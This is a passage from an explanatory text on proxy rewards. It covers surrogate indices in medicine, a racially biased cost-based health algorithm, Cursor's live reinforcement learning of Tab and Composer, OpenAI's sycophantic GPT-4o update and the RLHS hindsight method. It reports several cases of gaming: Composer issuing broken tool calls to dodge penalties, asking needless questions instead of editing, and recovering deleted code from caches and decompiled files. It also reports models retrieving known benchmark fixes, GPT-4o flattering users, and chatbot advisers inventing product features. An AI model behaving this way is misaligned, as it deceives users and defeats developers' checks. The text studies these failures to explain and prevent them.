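This is a bigger problem for a learner than for a trial. A trial compares two or three treatments, so researchers can check the condition for each. A sepsis learner has 25 options at every step, and the condition would have to hold for every sequence it might try. Any sequence that violated the condition could lead to reward hacking. For example, a learner that could prescribe encainide and was rewarded for steady heartbeats would have prescribed it.

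### Combining many early measurements

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Any single early measurement is likely to miss some of a treatment's effects, so they combined many early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Their main example was a job-training programme whose effects take years to appear.

The method uses two sets of data. An older set records people's early measurements S, their background characteristics X and their late outcome Y, but they need not have received the new treatment. A new experiment records S, X and the treatment W, but it is too recent for Y. The *surrogate index* is the average late outcome, in the older data, of people with the same early measurements and background:

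h(S, X) = 𝔼[Y | S, X]

The estimated effect of the treatment is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

Suppose a hospital is testing a rehabilitation programme for people who have had heart attacks, and wants to know its effect on five-year survival. After three months, it checks whether each patient's blood pressure is under control and whether the patient can walk 400 metres. The survival rates in the second column come from older records, and the data in the other two columns come from the trial.

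| At three months | Five-year survival in older records | Share of programme group | Share of control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 50% | 35% |
| Blood pressure only | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Walking only | 84% | 20% | 25% |
| Neither | 70% | 10% | 20% |

The programme group's index is 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 84 + 0.1 × 70 = 84.8%. The control group's index is 82.5%, so the hospital would estimate that the programme saves 2.3 people in every hundred, nearly five years before it could count the survivors.

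This is valid under three assumptions. The hospital must have assigned patients to the groups at random, or in a way that the recorded characteristics fully explain. The programme must affect survival only through the measurements in the index, which is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set. And the link between the measurements and survival must be the same as in the older records, which may not be true if, say, treatment for people with high blood pressure has improved.

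The middle assumption is the hardest to meet. If the programme's exercises also caused fatal heart rhythms in three patients out of a hundred, and neither measurement reflected this, the true effect would be a loss of 0.7 lives per hundred instead of a gain of 2.3. Adding a heart-rhythm measurement could reveal the harm if the older records include enough people with the same problem. Athey and colleagues derive limits on how large the error can be, and suggest testing the index on outcomes observed in the meantime. Here the hospital could check whether the index correctly predicts survival after one year.

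A test of the method used data from a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over all nine years. This estimate had a standard error 35% smaller than the one based on the actual nine-year results, because the index leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the early measurements.

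A surrogate index is similar to a value function, since both estimate a later outcome from an earlier situation. That makes it a natural reward for a learner, which could then update every three months instead of every five years. But Athey and colleagues designed it to evaluate a treatment that has already been chosen. A learner rewarded by the index could raise it without improving the later outcome, for example by having patients practise the 400-metre walk just before the test. The hospital would still have to follow patients for the full five years and refit the index as results came in.

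### Health spending in place of health need

A substitute can also go wrong without any new treatment, if it measures some groups of people differently from others. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals and insurers use software to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software learns to predict a quantity, called a *label*, rather than learning by reinforcement, but a label raises the same problem as a reward.

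The software's designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The software predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year, because insurance records contain costs for everyone and sicker people usually cost more to treat. It didn't use race. Patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically.

At one large hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The software therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients and ranked them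 as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had had equal access to the programme, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected automatically, instead of 17.7%.

They then trained new versions on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The version trained on cost was not much better than the one trained on illness at finding the patients who would go on to be expensive, so the hospital would have lost little by switching.

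The company that made the software repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Among patients above the programme's threshold, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

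The new label is still a proxy, because a chronic condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. Zhao points out that such errors can reinforce themselves when a system keeps learning from its own decisions. If a hospital gives a group less help, it will observe less benefit from helping them, and the next version of the software may give them even less.

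## Coding assistants: learning from what users do with the code

A programmer who asks an assistant for code usually reacts within an hour by keeping it, rewriting it, deleting it or complaining. An assistant built into the programmer's editor can record these reactions without asking for a rating, so its developers get feedback much sooner than doctors who measure survival. But the developers want software that works and stays easy to change, and a hidden bug can take months to appear. Whether the programmer keeps the code is a surrogate for how well it works later, as blood pressure is for survival.

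Cursor has trained two of its models on users' reactions. One suggests small edits as people type, and the other, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code across a project.

### Rewarding accepted suggestions

The smaller model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

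0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The developers choose this threshold when they set the rewards. If an accepted suggestion scored 0.5 and a rejected one −0.5, the threshold would be 50%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the 79 the new one made in the same period. They would get the same amount of useful help but reject about 49 suggestions instead of 70, so the gain comes almost entirely from fewer interruptions.

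Acceptance is also a crude measure of a suggestion's quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this training, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A good suggestion is therefore counted as rejected if the programmer spends eleven seconds reading it, while a bad one is counted as accepted even if the programmer later deletes it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% rise in the acceptance rate and a 20% rise in characters that users accepted and then kept. The second figure at least accounts for suggestions that users accept and then delete.

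### The five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer. Developers normally train coding agents in simulated environments, which work well because a computer is easy to copy. Users are much harder to simulate, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions.

Each cycle begins when Cursor releases a version of Composer to users. Software in the editor records what users do with Composer's output, and Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) from this data into rewards. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's weights to raise the reward. Engineers then run the new version through standard tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, and release it if it isn't significantly worse than the last one. The cycle takes about five hours, compared with one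 and a half to two hours for Tab.

The company wants each batch of data to come from the version it is training because of how the update works. For a policy π that takes action a in situation s and earns reward R, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest is

𝔼[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Each recorded action therefore shifts the weights towards repeating it, in proportion to its reward. The average 𝔼 has to count each action as often as the current policy takes it.

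Suppose that in some situation the current version makes suggestions A and B half the time each, and that A gets an average reward of 0.2 and B gets 0.3. In fresh data, the total push towards A is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the push towards B is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so training favours B. If the data came from an older version that suggested A 90% of the time, the push towards A would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the push towards B would be 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so training would favour the worse suggestion. Developers can correct for this, for example by reweighting old data as researchers do with hospital records, but the correction becomes less reliable the more the two versions differ.

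Jackson and colleagues add that training on old data makes it easier to push a change too far. If one version of the assistant writes overlong explanations, its users will tend to prefer the shorter ones. An update on these users' preferences shortens the explanations, which helps. A second update on the same preferences shortens them again, because the data include no complaints that an explanation was too short.

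### What the live tests measured

Cursor served an improved version of Composer 1.5 and the previous version to different groups of users. With the improved version, the code edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. The company uses similar measures for the software that surrounds its models. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe tracking what fraction of an agent's changes remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. They also have a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

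These improvements are small, and only a product with many users could measure them. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates. If 10% of conversations had originally contained a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% fall would lower that to about 9.7%. By the formula used earlier for the percentages tutor, detecting that difference would take about 142,000 conversations with each version.

Faster responses may have caused part of the improvement, since people who wait less probably complain less. The measures also cover only the period soon after an edit, so they don't count bugs that appear months later, security holes that nobody has exploited yet, or code that works but is hard to change.

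### Code that users keep and later have to fix

Researchers have followed code for longer in public projects, and the results suggest that people can keep code without being happy with it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line that people and coding agents added to 182 projects over about a year. Later changes replaced or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, after adjustment for project and file type. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. An automatic scanner also reported serious security warnings 51% more often per line in agents' code.

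A reward based only on whether code survives would not distinguish the two groups, although one needed more repairs. The absolute numbers are small, and more than 95% of agents' lines needed no bug fix in that time. Xia and Miller could identify agents' work only from names and signatures in the project records, so some of the "human" code was probably written with AI help, which would make the real gap larger.

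Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how much such findings depend on the method. They analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to compare code within one project or across projects. Code from agents that a person supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code under most of these choices. People appeared to change code from Devin, an agent that works alone, sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses that treated every line as independent, but in only 3 of the 22 that allowed for lines in the same project being changed together. When they repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data, they also found no significant difference in overall survival, but whether the extra corrections appeared depended on how they identified bug fixes.

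*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and a measure of complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The paper estimates that this build-up slowed later work. These projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before Composer existed, so the study doesn't cover live training. It does show that people can keep a lot of code that makes their own project harder to work on.

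### Broken commands that escaped a penalty

Jackson and colleagues describe two failures that live training produced. The first involved *tool calls*, the commands an agent issues to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks where it was likely to fail.

In an invented example, a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A serious attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Out of 100 sessions, Composer makes a serious attempt in 90 and issues a broken call in 10. Of the serious attempts, 18 succeed and 72 fail, so training mostly makes serious attempts less likely. The broken calls have no effect because nobody sees them. But the probabilities of Composer's possible actions must add up to 1, so broken calls become more common as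 serious attempts become rarer. With these rewards, a broken call scores higher on average than a serious attempt on any task with less than a 50% chance of success.

The fix was to count broken calls as failures. A broken call now earns −1 and a serious attempt averages −0.6, so trying scores higher unless success is impossible. Leaving out broken calls was the same mistake the tutor's designers would make by leaving out pupils who quit before the exam.

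### Questions that put off risky edits

The second, less obvious failure was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward never began to discourage asking, and the share of responses containing an edit fell steeply.

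Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the reward that they don't explain, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. For some request, an immediate edit has a 60% chance of being good. Asking one question first raises the chance to 70%, and asking a second raises it to 75%.

| What Composer does | Chance of a good edit | Reward if questions are free | Reward if each question costs 0.15 |
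|---|---|---|---|
| Edits at once | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Asks one question, then edits | 70% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Asks two questions, then edits | 75% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the reward function doesn't penalise questions, asking another one increases the expected reward whenever it helps at all, however much of the user's time it takes. With a small penalty, the best plan is to ask once and then make the edit. If the request is clear enough that an immediate edit is good 95% of the time, even one question isn't worth asking. Cursor changed its reward function to stabilise the behaviour, though it doesn't say how.

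The share of edits that users kept, one of the two main measures in the live tests, would not have revealed this failure and might even have risen. Suppose users send 50 easy requests, where they would keep 90% of Composer's edits, and 50 hard ones, where they would keep half. If Composer makes one edit per request, they keep 70 of 100. If it asks questions on the hard requests and the users give up, they keep 45 of 50. The share kept rises from 70% to 90%, but the number of kept edits falls by more than a third. Cursor caught the problem because it also monitored how often Composer made edits.

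### Recovering deleted code in simulated tasks

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes artificial training tasks built from working projects. One agent deletes the code for a feature while keeping the rest of the project running, and Composer then has to write the feature again. The project's own tests check the result, so the reward can be calculated without a user and with little compute. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor.

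As Composer improved, it found ways to recover what the first agent had deleted. In one case it found a cache left by a type checker, a tool that checks whether pieces of a Python program fit together. It worked out the cache's file format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which lists the function's inputs and output. In another case, it converted compiled Java files back into readable code to reconstruct an interface. The reward from the tests was the same whether Composer had designed the code or recovered it. Cursor wanted to train the model to build features, but the reward also trained it to search for traces of the deleted code. A human programmer might well look in the same places, though, and a signature is only a small part of a function. Engineers found these cases using other AI agents that monitored the training.

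Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured a similar problem in SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. Composer 2.5 solved 74.7% of the tasks in the usual set-up, but only 54.0% when Jain removed the project's history and blocked most internet access so that the model couldn't look up the original fix. Some of the drop could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. But an AI auditor that read the records of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged that 63% of that model's successful solutions had retrieved the known fix.

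Developers can reduce this kind of cheating by monitoring how the agent works as well as whether the tests pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) found that the team's model succeeded on 72% of training tasks when it retrieved existing solutions, compared with 60% overall. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and began monitoring the model's behaviour, the share of tasks it solved by cheating on three versions of a standard coding test fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

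Some evidence also suggests that simulated success is a poor guide to real success. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an agent's work had gone well. Their real-world measure was *code survival*, the fraction of the agent's lines that remained when the finished change was merged into the user's project. Models that learned only from test results predicted survival no better than chance. However, the researchers could trace survival for only 4% of about 152,000 pieces of work, because many never led to a recorded change. A company that owns the code editor can see much more of what users do with the code.

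### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely to occur but less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they complain when the model cheats, and each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

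That conclusion follows if its condition holds, but the condition didn't hold in either of Cursor's failures. Users whose requests ended in a broken command were presumably annoyed, but the system discarded their sessions. Users who got a question instead of an edit may have been annoyed too, but the reward didn't count it. Both times, the reward rose for the wrong reason even though real people were using the system, because users can correct a learner only through the signals that developers choose to record.

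The argument for learning from users is stronger for faults that they notice. Rewriting the tests to make them pass doesn't help a model if the user opens the program and a button doesn't work. The Qwen Team considers users the most faithful judges of a coding agent because they made the request. Training on feedback mined from past conversations raised the team's model's score on a private test by 13.3 points. But the team also argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as the model improves, and that developers have to keep rebuilding it.

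Many users don't look closely enough to notice most faults. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, according to Cursor's data, the share of Cursor users who let agents save changes to a project without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more maintenance relative to human code in projects that accepted more changes without review.

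Users may also keep code they know is flawed, because replacing it would take longer than putting up with it. This matters for training because a learner can influence how hard its code is to check and replace. Suppose Composer can solve a task with a short, tidy change or a long, tangled one, and that 30% of each kind contain a flaw. Users find 80% of the flaws in short changes and 30% of those in long ones, and discard the changes in which they find a flaw. They keep 76% of the short changes and 91% of the long ones. A reward for kept code would therefore favour the long changes, although 21% of them contain an undiscovered flaw, compared with 6% of the short ones. A complaint two days later might still count against a flawed change. No published evidence shows that Composer has learned to prefer long changes, but the keep rate alone wouldn't reveal it.

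Differences between users also distort the signal. According to Cursor, whether people accept an agent's edits depends partly on their threshold for using generated code, and experienced developers accept edits more often than beginners. If more experienced people join one group in a test, the acceptance rate can rise with no change in the code. Random assignment deals with this when two versions are compared, but not when one month is compared with the next.

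Cursor could test its claim by following a random sample of kept edits for six months and counting the bugs. If it released a new version every five hours, it could have released more than 800 by then, so the results would arrive too late to train the version that wrote the code. Cursor could still use them to check whether kept edits and satisfied replies predict fewer bugs, and adjust the reward accordingly, as a hospital would refit a surrogate index.

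### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours and return with finished work. Users will then respond less often but judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This should make each response more informative, but it makes credit assignment harder.

In a long coding task, a single mistake may hardly affect the final reward. Cursor has developed a partial remedy for this problem in training Composer 2.5. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the developers insert a short reminder at the point of the mistake, listing the tools that do exist. They see how the reminder changes the model's probabilities for its next action, then train the model to give those probabilities without it, for that step only. This works for mistakes that someone can identify and describe in a hint, but a user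 who rejects six hours of work may not know which step went wrong.

Cursor's more recent models also rely heavily on environments built for training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Its reinforcement learning, however, used difficult problems for which engineers had specified how to check a solution. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the two companies weighted this training towards problems that take many hours for the later model.

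## Advice: rating an answer before or after its consequences

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered people. Users' ratings had probably encouraged this. A programmer can run an assistant's code before rating it, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job usually rates the answer long before finding out how the decision turned out.

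OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that the company finished releasing on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing the following Monday. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Besides praising users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

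OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with the update's changes involving the model's memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

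In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. If clicks make up 30% of the reward, the candid answer earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 and the flattering one earns 0.52. If clicks make up 50%, the candid answer earns 0.55 and the flattering one 0.60, so training favours flattery even though the scores on both signals are unchanged.

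OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions. The small group of users who tried it liked it, but this was weak evidence because the trial was based partly on the same thumbs ratings that training had just rewarded. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

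### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By August, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. These visits come later than a click, but people may also return because they enjoy the flattery or have come to depend on ChatGPT.

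The best-documented change is a direct penalty for sycophancy. In training GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The penalty seems to have worked well against a fault OpenAI already knew about. But the score still depends on what the answer says, so it can't detect bad advice given in a neutral tone.

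OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) proposed a more general remedy, which is to let the judge see an answer's consequences before rating it. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates those consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical.

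Their explanation of flattery and false promises starts from what an immediate rating measures. The person has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the adviser has just influenced that guess. *Foresight value* is how well the person expects things to go. *Hindsight value* is how well things can be expected to go according to a source that the adviser's words don't influence. In slightly simplified notation,

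foresight value = 𝔼[U(s, z)], where s ∼ b(z)

hindsight value = 𝔼[U(s, z)], where s ∼ P

Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have which features, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. In the first line, s comes from the customer's own beliefs, b(z). In the second, it comes from a *world model*, P, a program that predicts the consequences of an action.

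Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. Buying a suitable television is worth +1 to the customer, buying an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without one 0. If the adviser admits that none is suitable, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the adviser falsely says that one has 8K resolution, and the customer is 95% sure that this is true and buys it, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, and the hindsight value is −1.

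An adviser can raise foresight value by helping the customer choose better or by making a poor choice sound good. The adviser's words can still affect hindsight value by influencing what the customer buys, but they no longer affect the estimate of how good the purchase is. Exaggeration doesn't change the product, so it raises hindsight value only if it leads the customer to a better purchase.

### Simulated shops, restaurants and courses

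Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot advises on products, restaurants or online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In every conversation the customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the table of features, some of which are listed as "not specified", so the customer has to ask about them.

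The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the consequences and judged the service. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. For each pair, the simulated customer dealt with two shops' chatbots and then chose the one with the better service.

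The experiments differed in what the customer knew when making that choice. With immediate feedback, the customer had seen only the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, the customer also learned how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer learned everything about all the options.

The researchers measured the actual result with a utility score that they did not use in training. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and the customer pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the score is 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8.

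The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RECAP outperformed on the robots, trains the adviser using a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it directly on the preference pairs.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | Utility |
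|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose throughout training while utility fell. By the end, the PPO adviser's customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Their average utility was −0.71, and since no customer can score below −1, at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, a DPO adviser correctly listed the two televisions with 8K resolution, then recommended a cheaper third one and claimed that it also had 8K, although the table of features gave no resolution for it.

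PPO did more damage than DPO when both were trained on the same kind of feedback. That fits Goodhart's law, since PPO keeps generating new answers and pushing them towards a higher score, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs.

Hindsight feedback made utility positive, but only 0.18 out of a maximum of 1. Ratings were much lower than with immediate feedback, so a company that judged the two advisers by their ratings would choose the worse one. In the restaurant and course settings, where Llama-3-8B was the adviser, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility substantially.

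### Two hundred real shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbot advisers based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Each person had to find a product with a particular feature and could ask the chatbot about features and prices. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

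| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers' first ratings were almost equal, although one adviser was much worse. For the adviser trained on immediate feedback, a customer's first rating did not correlate significantly with their utility. It did for the other adviser, presumably because its customers had accurate information when they gave the rating.

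This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can help real ones, at least when the task is the same. But the purchases were imaginary, the study took about five minutes, and each buyer had a single requirement that the product either met or didn't. Someone advised on whether to move to another city would find it much harder to judge the advice, even years later.

Liang and colleagues also ran general tests on models trained only on shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, the original Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time on question answering, compared with 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight feedback. Guessing would score about 50%, because the test asks for a yes or a no. On similar tasks in the TrustLLM benchmark, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight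 feedback.

These results suggest that learning to mislead customers can make a model less truthful elsewhere. The gains from hindsight feedback are less impressive, because the original model was weak. Sycophancy, measured by how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, changed little, from 0.685 originally to 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback.

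### When a simulated consequence misleads

During training, a language model simulated the customers, the world and the judge. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems. The world model may be wrong about a product, but if it never receives the adviser's sales pitch, the adviser can't make it more wrong by exaggerating.

They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the adviser's own model, Llama-2-7B, which predicted outcomes less accurately. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

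Random mistakes mostly just slow learning, as they do when a model judges a robot. Suppose the world model gets the result wrong 20% of the time, whatever the product. A suitable product then earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, an unsuitable one earns −0.6, and buying nothing still earns 0. Suitable products still earn the most, so the adviser learns to recommend them. This ranking disappears only when the world model is wrong half the time.

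Systematic mistakes in the world model, however, can bring back the incentive to deceive, which the argument was supposed to rule out. Suppose the world model predicts that an expensive data science course gets 60% of its students a job, when the true figure is 20%, and correctly predicts that a cheap course gets 30% of them a job. The adviser then gets a higher reward whenever a student picks the expensive course. If students hesitate over the price, the adviser can increase its reward by inventing a job guarantee. The false claim isn't an input to the world model, but it can influence the student's choice. The shopping experiment was unlikely to expose this problem, because the right answer was always in a table.

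Developers may also introduce such errors when they train the world model. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that listed the possible results of a push and gave each one a probability. At first, its estimates of the danger were off by only 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the standard formula that turns the difference between two scores into a chance of being preferred. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto results that never happen in the given situation, and the model held back safe pushes. When they trained it on outcomes instead, the probability on such results stayed at or below 1.4 points. The task is narrow, but developers commonly use comparisons to train the chat models that might serve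 as simulators.

The argument also depends on the world model not receiving the conversation as input. If the input includes a claim that a television has 8K resolution, the model's prediction of whether the buyer will be happy may assume the claim is true, which makes the prediction another foresight value. This is easy to avoid in a shop, where the world model needs only the product and the requirement. It is harder with advice about a quarrel, because much of the information the world model needs comes from the conversation itself.

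A customer with partial hindsight learns only about the product they bought, and one adviser exploited this. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the adviser named only the $950 one and claimed that no other model met the requirement. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81. They would have learned afterwards that the racks did adjust, but not that a suitable model was $180 cheaper. An adviser trained on immediate feedback did worse in the same situation, sending the customer to a $584 dishwasher whose racks the table didn't describe. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper suitable model, but real customers seldom learn about everything they didn't buy.

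The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, the part it leaves out can change the comparison between two advisers by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. This limit is a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest difference there could be. With weekly steps and γ at 0.9, a four-week simulation leaves up to 59% of that difference unseen, and a one-year simulation leaves less than half a per cent. The proof assumes that the simulated weeks match reality, which gets harder to achieve the further ahead the simulation runs. Liang and colleagues accept that a single question to a world model may not be enough when one event leads to another over a long period.

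The study also compared the simulated judge with people. In ten shopping scenarios, 30 people each compared two shops, and the judge's preference matched the majority's every time. Its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

### What people report later

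People's reports of what actually happened could show where a simulation goes wrong, and people are willing to give them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later to report what had happened.

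About 76% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it, and the rate stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high. But their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's right after the conversation, and there was no detectable difference at the follow-up.

The researchers collected these reports but didn't use them to train a model, and the results suggest that training on them would be hard. People who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and the gap was the same in the hobbies group. Luettgau and colleagues caution that the gap may be confounded, because people who are ready to make a change may both follow advice and feel better anyway. If people were randomly assigned to two versions of the same adviser, a developer would still struggle to tell the versions apart by well-being,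 which barely differed even between people who got personal advice and people who chatted about hobbies.

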